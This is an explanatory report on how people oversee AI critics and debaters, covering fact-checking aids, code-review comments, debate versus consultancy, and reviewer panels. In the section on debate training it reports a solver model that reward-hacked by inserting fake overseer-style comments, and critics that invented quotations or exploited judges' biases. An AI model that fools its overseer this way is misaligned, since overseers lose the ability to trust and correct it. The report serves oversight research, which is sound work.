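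Quotes also require the rater to reach a judgment, as do designs that make people think before they see an AI's answer, but quotes make the judgment easier by saving some of the searching. Finding the right passage seems to matter here, since raters who saw the search results without the selected quotes were right 68.7% of the time, hardly more than those with no help.

More surprisingly, confidence scores did not protect people, even though the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and was low on these sentences. One possible reason is that a score of "60%" still means the AI is more likely to be right than wrong. A rater with no firm opinion may therefore agree with the AI every time, even though a rater who was right 67% of the time unaided would usually have done better to trust their own judgment.

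Warnings and money did not solve the problem either. Raters saw warnings in several places on the display that the AI could be misleading. In a further test, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. With this offer, unaided raters scored 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, up from 61.4% without it. Raters who had the same offer and saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than the unaided raters.

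The evidence that verdicts and reasoning mislead people is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that quotes help is weaker. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none of them had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still produce a p-value this low about one time in five. When raters could earn the bonus, those with quotes scored 72.4% and those without scored 68.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

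Quotes can also be biased, because an AI that has reached the wrong verdict may have selected only the passages that support it. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, so they could not tell how raters performed when the quotes themselves were misleading.

The best display also depends on how often the AI is right about the cases people see. In the table, showing the reasoning and verdict gains about 7 points over quotes alone when the AI is right and loses about 19 when it is wrong, so it does better overall if the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. Consistent with this, some of the fuller displays did better than quotes on sentences where the AI was more confident. But the AI alone did even better on those sentences, so there was little reason to ask a person.

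In code review, the closest equivalent to a quote is something the engineer can check directly, such as an input that makes the program charge a customer twice. A failing test has an advantage over a quote because the engineer can run it, but it can still mislead if the critic has misunderstood what the program should do.

### Why the benefit faded with practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with people from the same pool, who by then had more practice at checking facts. Individual raters without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the hard sentences, quotes no longer made a significant difference. Raters were significantly less accurate when shown the reasoning, verdict and confidence score together than when given no help.

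This probably happened because the raters had improved and the AI had not. Raters who have learned to find good sources gain little from an assistant that finds them. The assistant still gives wrong verdicts as often as before, and these can now mislead raters on more questions they would have judged correctly alone. For the same reason, the best weight on a critic in the formula falls as the overseer becomes more accurate. Some of the rise in accuracy may also have come from weaker raters dropping out, but that would reduce the assistant's value in the same way.

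Practice may also explain part of the headline gain, from 89.3% with unaided raters in the first round to 91.3% with raters who saw quotes. The raters who saw quotes came later, and many could have taken part before. In the final round, overall accuracy was 90.3% when unaided raters handled the low-confidence sentences, so perhaps half of the two-point gain came from practice rather than from the quotes.

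A company that tests its display on newly hired engineers could make the same mistake in reverse and keep a feature that harms them a year later. The company needs to repeat the comparison as the engineers gain experience and whenever it replaces the critic, since a better critic could make a fuller display worthwhile again.

### Showing more than one answer

Another way to discourage people from copying the AI is to show them an alternative. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), online participants saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. They got this help only on questions where the model's confidence was low. The results cover 122 of those questions, from a full set of 1,886 on subjects ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception.

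The two suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points on questions where the model's first answer was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. Their evidence is weaker than the DeepMind study's, because accuracy did not fall on the questions the model got wrong, and correct suggestions would help more than incorrect ones even if people used them sensibly. But participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, which was also on the screen and was sometimes right when the first was wrong.

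The study also tested a way to avoid showing people an answer to the whole question. The model broke each question into about nine smaller ones and passed those it was unsure of to a person. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, but not at all on the three sets of questions about deception. There, the smaller questions covered the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. With 122 questions spread over eight sources, the figures for any one source are rough. Still, a critic that turns a code review into a checklist could similarly cover whether each function works but leave out whether the change should be made at all.

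Sending low-confidence questions to people raised overall accuracy in this study only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was wrong and the people right on just 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones. At least without help, people were less accurate than the model even where it was unsure, whereas in the DeepMind study they were more accurate than the AI in such cases. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have done much better on the science questions.

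When the decision is to accept or reject, the two likeliest answers are always "accept" and "reject". Showing a case for each is a simple form of debate, which the tenth version of the DeepMind task tested. Raters who saw both cases were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less than raters with no help, though the difference was not significant. Their accuracy didn't rise when the AI's verdict was right or fall when it was wrong, so they may have ignored the material. This is a poor test of a well-designed debate, because raters had twice as much to read as in any other version and the model had no training in arguing for both sides.

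### Which comments are worth an engineer's time

So far the critic has made one objection at a time. A code critic can make dozens, and the engineer will stop reading if most are wrong or trivial. Trębacz and colleagues therefore designed OpenAI's reviewer to make fewer comments, accepting that it would miss some bugs, in return for a larger share of comments that were right. They describe the aim with a formula for the value of a comment:

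value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The first term is what the company expects to save by fixing a real bug. The engineer spends time checking the comment whether or not it is right. A false alarm does further damage, for instance if the engineer makes a needless change or starts to ignore the critic. The table applies the formula to three invented comments, with savings and losses in minutes of work.

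| Comment | Chance it is right | Saved if right | Checking | False alarm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May charge customers twice | 30% | 600 | 30 | 60 | +108 |
| Database search may be slow | 60% | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Spelling mistake in a note | 99% | 1 | 2 | 2 | About −1 |

The comment about double charging is probably wrong, but it is still the most valuable. It would be worth showing if its chance of being right were above about 14%. The spelling comment is almost certainly right, but dealing with it takes more time than it saves.

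The same arithmetic shows when a company should prefer a cautious critic. Suppose that a thorough setting produces ten comments on a change, three of them correct, and a cautious setting produces three, two of them correct. Each comment takes 20 minutes to check, and each false alarm wastes another 40. If catching a real bug saves 300 minutes, the thorough setting saves a net 420 minutes and the cautious one 500, even though the cautious one misses a bug. If catching a real bug saves 600 minutes, the thorough setting is better, by 1,320 to 1,100. The two settings are equal at 380 minutes. Catching a bug in payment software could easily save more than that, so the cautious setting that suits most code may be wrong for this company. For this reason, Trębacz and colleagues let users adjust how much their reviewer reports.

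The formula assumes the company gets the full saving from every correct comment, which requires the engineer to recognise it as correct. If engineers wrongly dismissed a third of the correct comments, the break-even point between the two settings would rise from 380 to 570 minutes. It would rise further if a long list of comments made them dismiss more of the correct ones.

The effort of checking matters less when no person has to do it. OpenAI also uses automated reviewers to train its coding models, where it prefers to tolerate more false alarms and catch as many mistakes as possible. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one reviewer for both purposes.

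Better information can reduce both missed problems and false alarms. A GPT-5 reviewer caught more of the serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run the code than when it saw only the changed lines. A company should probably try this before settling for a critic that reports fewer problems.

### What an author's response reveals

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was checking more than 100,000 outside code changes a day, as well as every change inside the company. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people.

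These rates show that engineers take the comments seriously. They do not show how many comments were right. Consider two invented reviewers that each make 100 comments:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct comments | 70 | 40 |
| Correct comments that authors act on | 50 | 26 |
| Wrong comments that authors act on | 3 | 27 |
| Total acted on | 53 | 53 |

Authors respond to both reviewers at the same rate. Authors reviewed by A ignore 20 real problems, while those reviewed by B make 27 unnecessary changes, some of which may introduce bugs.

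Engineers may act on a wrong comment because they believe it or because making a harmless change is quicker than arguing. At OpenAI, Codex often helps make the change, so going along with the reviewer takes less effort. Engineers may also ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor or because they plan to fix it later.

Engineers are sometimes mistaken when they reject a comment. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the same reviewer, recalled several comments that had seemed wrong at first but turned out to be right after an hour of investigation. Most engineers will not spend an hour on a comment they believe is wrong. The experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also found it hard to judge comments on code they had not written. For the same reason, although more than 80% of users' reactions to the comments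 were positive, those reactions are better evidence that people like the comments than that the comments are accurate.

The gap between 46% and 53% is equally hard to interpret. The reviewer might be less accurate on Codex's code, or people might care less about fixing code they did not write. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on both kinds of code, even though Codex and the reviewer are the same model. But a flaw that Codex and the reviewer both miss produces no comment, so it can't affect either rate. When tested on problems that people had already identified, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of those in human-written code.

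How the code fares afterwards is better evidence. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer changes now need a bug fix after release. This is encouraging, but they give no figures, and other improvements at the company could have contributed. They also warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

### When the wording changes and the decision does not

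A control group would show how much of the response is due to the critic. One large field trial included such a group. In late 2024, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, used an AI system to comment on researchers' reviews of papers submitted to its 2025 meeting. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews. The AI sent feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews about an hour after they were submitted, and reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the feedback.

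Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group, which received none, so roughly a third of the revisions might have happened anyway. The AI sent no feedback on some of the selected reviews, mostly because they were already good, so the two rates are not quite comparable. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the rate for all the selected reviews would be 22.4%, still far above the control group's.

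The feedback had much less effect on reviewers' judgments of the papers. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% in the control group. That difference was statistically significant but tiny, and the average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was also not significant.

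This does not mean that reviewers refuse to change their minds, because the system mostly asked them to make vague criticisms more specific. It had no access to their scores and was instructed not to comment on them. It could also point out where a reviewer had misunderstood a paper, but it rarely did, because it had to be certain and quote a passage as proof. Zou and Thakkar explain in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* that the aim was to improve the discussion between authors and reviewers, not to argue for or against a paper. By that standard it worked. Two researchers who did not know which review had been revised preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs, although the sample included only reviewers who had adopted most of their feedback.

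*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 of the reviewers. One described the result as "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Forty said they had intended to revise their review, and 29 (57%) said they had done so. That is about twice the rate in the trial, so reviewers who had used the feedback were probably more likely to answer the survey. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. Those who didn't revise mostly said that the suggestions were redundant or concerned only their wording, and one said they had been lazy.

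A company would have judged this critic influential if it counted edited reviews, but almost without effect if it counted changed scores. In code review, the company could likewise record changes to the engineer's verdict separately from changes to the code. It could also copy the trial's control group by holding back a random share of the critic's less serious comments until just before release. If authors fix many of those problems unprompted, the critic deserves less credit than its response rate suggests. Independent tests would then show how many of the held-back comments were right.

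## One AI advocate or two opposing ones

Companies build AI code reviewers and fact-checkers to report problems, but an AI system can also argue well for a wrong answer. A reviewer might report that correct payment code is broken, and the engineer might not know enough to see why the reviewer is wrong. The company could have the reviewer argue alone, which researchers call consultancy, or have a second AI system argue the other side, which makes the review a debate.

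### How consultancy and debate work

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) traces the idea of debate to Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In 2018 they proposed that where people struggle to judge AI systems' solutions to a problem, two AI systems could help by debating which answer is right. An engineer who would never have found a subtle bug may still recognise it once a debater points to the line. Debate can work even if the debaters aren't honest, because each can win by exposing the other's mistakes. But lying convincingly has to be harder than refuting a lie, or the better arguer will win even when its answer is wrong.

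*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used typical versions of both protocols. Participants read a claim about COVID-19, judged whether it was true and stated their confidence. In consultancy, OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it, "true" or "false", and answered the participant's questions. After it presented its final evidence, the participant judged the claim again. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the participant could question either copy in each round. In both protocols, GPT-4o had reference sources to cite.

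The consultant argues for the right answer about half the time. This makes the comparison with debate fairer, since one of the two debaters in each debate argues for the wrong answer, and it means overseers can't do well just by agreeing with the consultant.

Results up to 2024 were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In early experiments, short debates did not make people better at answering questions about long texts. Debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the overseer could not, such as the science-fiction story in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). But when the overseer had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the overseer answer alone.

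### How a lone advocate changes answers

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who completed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The ten-point gap in final accuracy was statistically significant. The gap was about 15 points among people with mainstream views and 5 among sceptics, for whom it was not significant.

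Accuracy hardly moved in consultancy, but many answers did:

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Participant right before | Participant right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with participant, right | 135 | 135 | 121 |
| Agreed with participant, wrong | 90 | 0 | 17 |
| Disagreed with participant, right | 83 | 0 | 62 |
| Disagreed with participant, wrong | 140 | 140 | 69 |
| All | 448 | 275 | 269 |

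Participants switched to the consultant's answer in 62 of the 83 sessions (74.7%) where it disagreed and was right, and in 71 of the 140 sessions (50.7%) where it disagreed and was wrong. They could partly tell good objections from bad ones, but they met many more bad ones because they were right about 61% of the time at the start, while the consultant was right only about half the time.

These rates imply a minimum standard for a lone critic. Let p be the share of disagreements in which the critic is right. Beneficial revisions outnumber harmful ones if

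74.7 × p > 50.7 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above 50.7 / (50.7 + 74.7), or about 40%. In the experiment it was 83/223, or 37%.

In the earlier code-review example, where 200 of 1,000 changes were flawed, the critic objected to 185 of the changes that the engineer had approved, and 90 of those objections (49%) were correct. An engineer who switched as often as these participants would make about 67 beneficial and 48 harmful revisions. If only 50 changes were flawed, about 17% of the same critic's objections would be correct, and the engineer would make about 17 beneficial and 57 harmful revisions. Engineers may well be better at judging objections to code than the public is at judging claims about a virus, which would lower the 40% threshold.

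Participants made 74 beneficial and 43 harmful revisions in the debate sessions, compared with 79 and 85 in consultancy (counts calculated from the published percentages). Debate's advantage came from participants abandoning right answers less often, since it did not correct more mistakes. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, participants who had started out right heard nobody defend their answer, whereas a debate always included that defence. But a debate also gives people who start out wrong a reason to stay wrong, which may be why it did not lead more of them to the right answer.

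Debate also left people with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

### A larger test with unfamiliar topics

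Most people already had opinions about COVID-19, but Carro and colleagues chose scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Each of their 507 participants saw only one debate or consultation. Participants first chose between a true and a false statement, for example about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or gave up researching them. They then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned one copy as a consultant, and chose again.

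Debate between two opposing AI advocates raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a single AI consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a statistically significant change. The consultant still raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73%, more than debate did (58% to 68%).

The debate group's low starting point makes its gain harder to interpret. When there are only two answers, people who are right 41.3% of the time can improve to about 50% by tossing a coin, which would produce more than half of the 16-point gain. But people who answered at random would also have abandoned about half of their correct first answers. In the debate group, 38 of the 92 people started out right and only 4 of them changed their minds, so the group wasn't simply answering at random.

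The two studies show much the same pattern when their results are expressed as shares of the right and wrong first answers:

| | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
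| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |

These rates allow a rough correction for the starting point. If the debate group had started at 51.3%, like the consultancy group, and revised its answers at the same rates as before, it would have finished at about 63%. That is a gain of 12 points instead of 16, so the low start explains roughly a quarter of the original gain. People who started at 41.3% and revised their answers at the consultancy rates would have risen to about 47%. Debate therefore still has an advantage of 10 to 14 points when both groups start from the same place.

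The significance tests above compare each group with its own first answers. Compared directly, the two groups' final answers differ by about 9 points (57.6% against 48.8%), which could easily be chance in groups of 92 and 80 people (p is about 0.25). The difference in abandoned right answers is much clearer: 4 of 38 against 18 of 41 (p is about 0.001). This is only one of several comparisons the data allow, but it matches the result in the larger set of COVID-19 sessions.

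Debate also left many people wrong. Carro and colleagues had asked participants about each topic in general before asking about the specific statement. Those with a mistaken general belief, such as that nobody has built a supersonic aircraft, improved the most, but their accuracy on the specific statement rose only from 20% to 44%.

### Votes, discussion and AI overseers

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether several overseers do better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority vote as its answer. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted the votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any arrangement they tried with people.

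Most of this gain came from the debate rather than the voting. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, people were right about 59% of the time after reading the debate. If three such people make independent errors, their majority is right about 63% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. Weighting votes by confidence produced the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups.

Discussion after the debate did not help. In groups of two to four people who talked for three to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Among people who instead talked with two AI models, one assigned to each side, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

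Debate was less reliable when the overseer was an AI model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of significance, and Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models barely changed. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the overseer new information. The larger models already had most of this information, so a debate added little and could still lead them to abandon a right answer.

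In other tests, the researchers instructed AI overseers to start with a true or false general belief, which lowered their accuracy to about 50%. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after the debate, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a correct majority gave way to a mistaken member. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven overseers drawn at random from five different models. These overseers also had different personas, so the variety of models or of personas could have caused the improvement.

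Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI overseers. GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy after a debate, about the same as people, and up to 78.5% when the researchers gave it the background and COVID-19 beliefs of one of their participants. Carro and colleagues gave models beliefs in a similar way and found no comparable advantage, so it would be premature to replace human overseers with models that imitate them.

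### When the overseer already knows the model's answer

In both studies, the side an AI argued for gave no evidence about which answer was right. An engineer reviewing AI-written code does have some evidence, because the coding system has already submitted the change as its answer and the engineer knows that its code is usually sound. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two-sided arguments in a situation more like the engineer's.

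Their first study gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants gave a first answer, questioned an OpenAI model and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it.

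Reading both arguments made people less deferential to the model. Recchia and colleagues measured this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an answer is right and the probability that it is wrong. Participants who had read both arguments moved 1.07 towards the model's answer, and the others moved 1.60. Someone who started at 50% confidence in the model's answer would end at 74% after reading both arguments and at 83% otherwise.

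Participants who had read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, with no clear loss on the others. But the model got only one question in four wrong, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. It was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, while the model alone scored 75%. The researchers had not planned the analysis of the model's mistakes, so that result needs confirmation.

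The 72 conversations in which people caught the model's mistakes are also less reassuring than they seem. In 20, the model simply switched to supporting the right answer. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from its responses. Such questioning would be much less useful against a system that argued consistently for a false answer.

Recchia and colleagues ran the second study, which did not test two-sided arguments. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, participants stated their initial view, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

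The list did not help. Participants with it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. More worryingly, online research made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think participants became surer of the conclusion whenever they confirmed any part of the reasoning behind it. Offering some participants a $15 bonus per correct answer did not prevent this.

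Similarly, an engineer reviewing code could confirm that five functions do what the coding system said and then feel surer about a sixth that charges customers twice. GPT-4's answers may also have discouraged good independent work. Ten people who did the same task without AI help were right 73% of the time on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, although two others did very badly.

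### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they compare debate with. A consultant that is right half the time is easy to beat. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, participants ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If the consultant had been right in 75% of sessions, and participants had reacted in the same way, their accuracy would have been

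0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% = 72%

which is slightly better than the 70.1% they achieved with debate. The two protocols would draw level with a consultant that was right about 70% of the time. People would probably also follow a consultant more often if they knew it was usually right, which would bring them closer to 75%. So debate can beat one advisor and lose to another even if overseers behave in exactly the same way.

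A company that already has a good coding system should therefore compare debate with the default of letting the engineer see the code and decide. Debate may still be worth having where missed flaws are the more serious mistake, because two-sided arguments helped participants in Recchia and colleagues' study on the questions the model got wrong.

The studies also used different kinds of debate. Recchia and colleagues' participants read one argument for each side, with no rebuttals. The COVID-19 debates had three rounds, in which the debaters could attack each other's evidence and the participant could question them. Nobody has yet shown which of these features matters. A useful test would compare debate with "double consultancy", in which two consultants argue for opposite answers but never see each other's arguments. Recchia and colleagues note that Arnesen, Rein and Michael tried this in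 2024 and found it harder for debate to beat than their other alternatives. If double consultancy works as well as debate, the benefit comes from hearing both cases rather than from the debaters responding to each other.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found that when debaters have no information that the overseer lacks, debate helps only if they are better than the overseer at telling right answers from wrong ones. The overseers in that study were AI models, and most of their errors were approvals of wrong answers (at least 70% in 14 of the 20 combinations of models, tasks and protocols). An overseer who tends to approve too much needs an opponent more than they need another advocate. In code review, the submitted change already serves as the case for approval, so the company may need only a critic to argue against it and a chance for the coding system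 to reply.

### Debaters that learn to exploit the overseer

The debaters in these experiments were not trained to persuade a particular overseer. Such training might teach them any tactic that wins, including tricks unrelated to the truth. Recchia and colleagues point out that in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, overseers already agreed more often with lone advocates, called consultants, when the consultants were more capable, and became less accurate as a result. In debate, an opponent can object to a trick, but the overseer still has to recognize that the objection is right.

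Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people fall for such tricks even when an opponent can reply. They had AI models debate which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a common weakness in human judgment, without changing the facts of the story. The rewrites made the arguments longer, added jargon, included logical fallacies or repeatedly anchored the reader to an early piece of information. The manipulative side accused the real culprit in some versions and an innocent suspect in others.

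Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them. In an otherwise even contest, that side would win about 59% of the time. The four manipulations had similar effects, but the study had too few participants to establish that any single one worked.

Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so random bad rhetoric would probably have less effect. But training could select tricks similarly, with far more attempts. Only 30% of participants given a manipulated debate identified which side was using a trick. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, so spotting manipulation may protect people.

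Participants were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This effect looks larger than that of the tricks, but the study used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story. The real culprit's accuser went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two may simply have been easier. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by producing each debate in both orders, and any company that shows engineers two opposing arguments can easily do the same.

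### Training with a debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied what happens when models train against an overseer. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker Gemini model, acting as the overseer, accepted its answer. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to monitor the training.

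Without an opponent, the solver soon learned to fool the overseer. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It added comments to its solutions that were made to look as if they came from the overseer or a critic. By 30% through training, it did this in about 90% of cases. The overseer accepted more and more unjustified steps, and its reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution and received whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The overseer then stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters more than the two-point improvement. Without known answers, a company can't tell when to stop training,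 so a method whose accuracy collapses after its peak is risky.

This result depended on restricting the critic. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques, which the overseer mistook for better ones, and it won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the overseer unless designers impose some restriction of this kind. Telling the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions did not help, because it received more reward for objecting and learned to object anyway.

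The overseer's ability mattered too. When the researchers weakened the overseer by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply undid much of the damage, and the solver's accuracy nearly matched what it had achieved with the stronger overseer and no reply. With the stronger overseer, a reply made no difference.

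Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for persuading the overseer of the truth, whichever side that was. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions. This gap between recognising the truth and persuading the overseer of it casts some doubt on the assumption that truth is easier to defend.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) went less well. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the overseer with spurious objections. A key difference, they point out, is that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, whereas Kenton and colleagues' model still had a lot of room to improve. Both experiments used problems with definite answers. Persuasion could be harder to tell from sound reasoning when a question has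 no definite answer, such as whether a piece of software is well designed.

### Other defences

A dishonest debater could hide an error in an argument so complicated that its opponent can't locate it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a theoretical answer that changes the structure of the debate. In its recursive protocol, the debaters break a hard question into simpler ones so that a person has to judge only a small part of the argument.

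This still depends on the person judging the small part correctly. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that dishonest debaters could win recursive debates by steering the argument towards any systematic mistakes overseers make. Voudouris and colleagues propose juries whose members have different weaknesses. Carro and colleagues' results give this some support, because discussion helped only panels that mixed different models. However, their debaters had not been trained to exploit anyone's weaknesses.

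Liu and colleagues suggest helping the individual overseer instead, with a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as a suspect's motive. Better judges may pay more attention to physical evidence, so it would take an experiment to show whether directing people to it makes them more accurate.

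A company can create the same pressure without setting up a debate. If it keeps adjusting its code critic to increase the share of comments that engineers act on, it rewards the critic for persuading them, and the critic may end up producing longer or more alarming comments instead of correct ones. It would be safer to reward the critic for flaws that a test or a later failure confirms, and to penalize it for false objections, even those the engineer believed.

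## Using several human reviewers

A company can assign several engineers to review the same change. They can vote separately, revise their verdicts after seeing each other's, talk until they agree, or work as two reviewers and an arbiter who settles disagreements. Extra reviewers help only if they make different mistakes, and each procedure can undermine that independence in a different way.

| Procedure | What another reviewer can change | How independence is lost |
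|---|---|---|
| Separate votes | The outcome, but nobody else's verdict | Reviewers share training, tools or an AI critique |
| Seeing each other's scores | The outcome and other people's scores | Reviewers move towards a score without knowing the reasons for it |
| Discussion to agreement | Everyone's reasons and verdicts | Early, confident or senior speakers sway the rest |
| Second reader and arbiter | Only cases where the two readers disagree | The second reader sees the first verdict, or both miss the same flaw |

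### Separate votes

Suppose three engineers each judge 75% of changes correctly, and their errors are independent. All three are right 0.75³ = 42% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 42% of the time. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time. A majority of five such engineers would be right 90% of the time.

If the three engineers share all their errors, they always vote the same way, and the majority is right 75% of the time, the same as each engineer alone. If they vote identically on half of the changes and independently on the other half, the majority is right about 80% of the time. Voting improved the fact-checkers' accuracy in the DeepMind study by a similar amount, from 75.1% to 80.6%, so they probably shared some errors.

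This example assumes that engineers judge sound and flawed code equally well. The engineer in the earlier workload accepted 95% of sound changes but rejected only 40% of flawed ones. The table shows how three such engineers would judge 800 sound and 200 flawed changes if their errors were independent.

| Rule | Flawed changes caught | Sound changes rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer decides | 80 | 40 | 84% |
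| Majority of three | 70 | 6 | 86.5% |
| Any one of three can reject | 157 | 114 | 84.3% |

The voting rule can matter more than the number of voters. A majority vote is more accurate than one engineer but lets more flawed changes through, because most engineers miss a typical flaw and the one who spots it is usually outvoted. Letting any engineer reject a change catches more than twice as many flaws as a majority vote but also causes 108 more needless rejections. It is the better rule if a missed flaw does more than about 1.25 times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is very likely in payment software.

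### Seeing other reviewers' scores

Votes stop being independent when people know how others have voted. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt compared voters exposed to social influence with voters who answered independently. On 25 questions, the independent voters produced more correct majorities in every session except one, which was a tie. In one session, the independent voters reached 24 correct majorities and the influenced voters reached 17.

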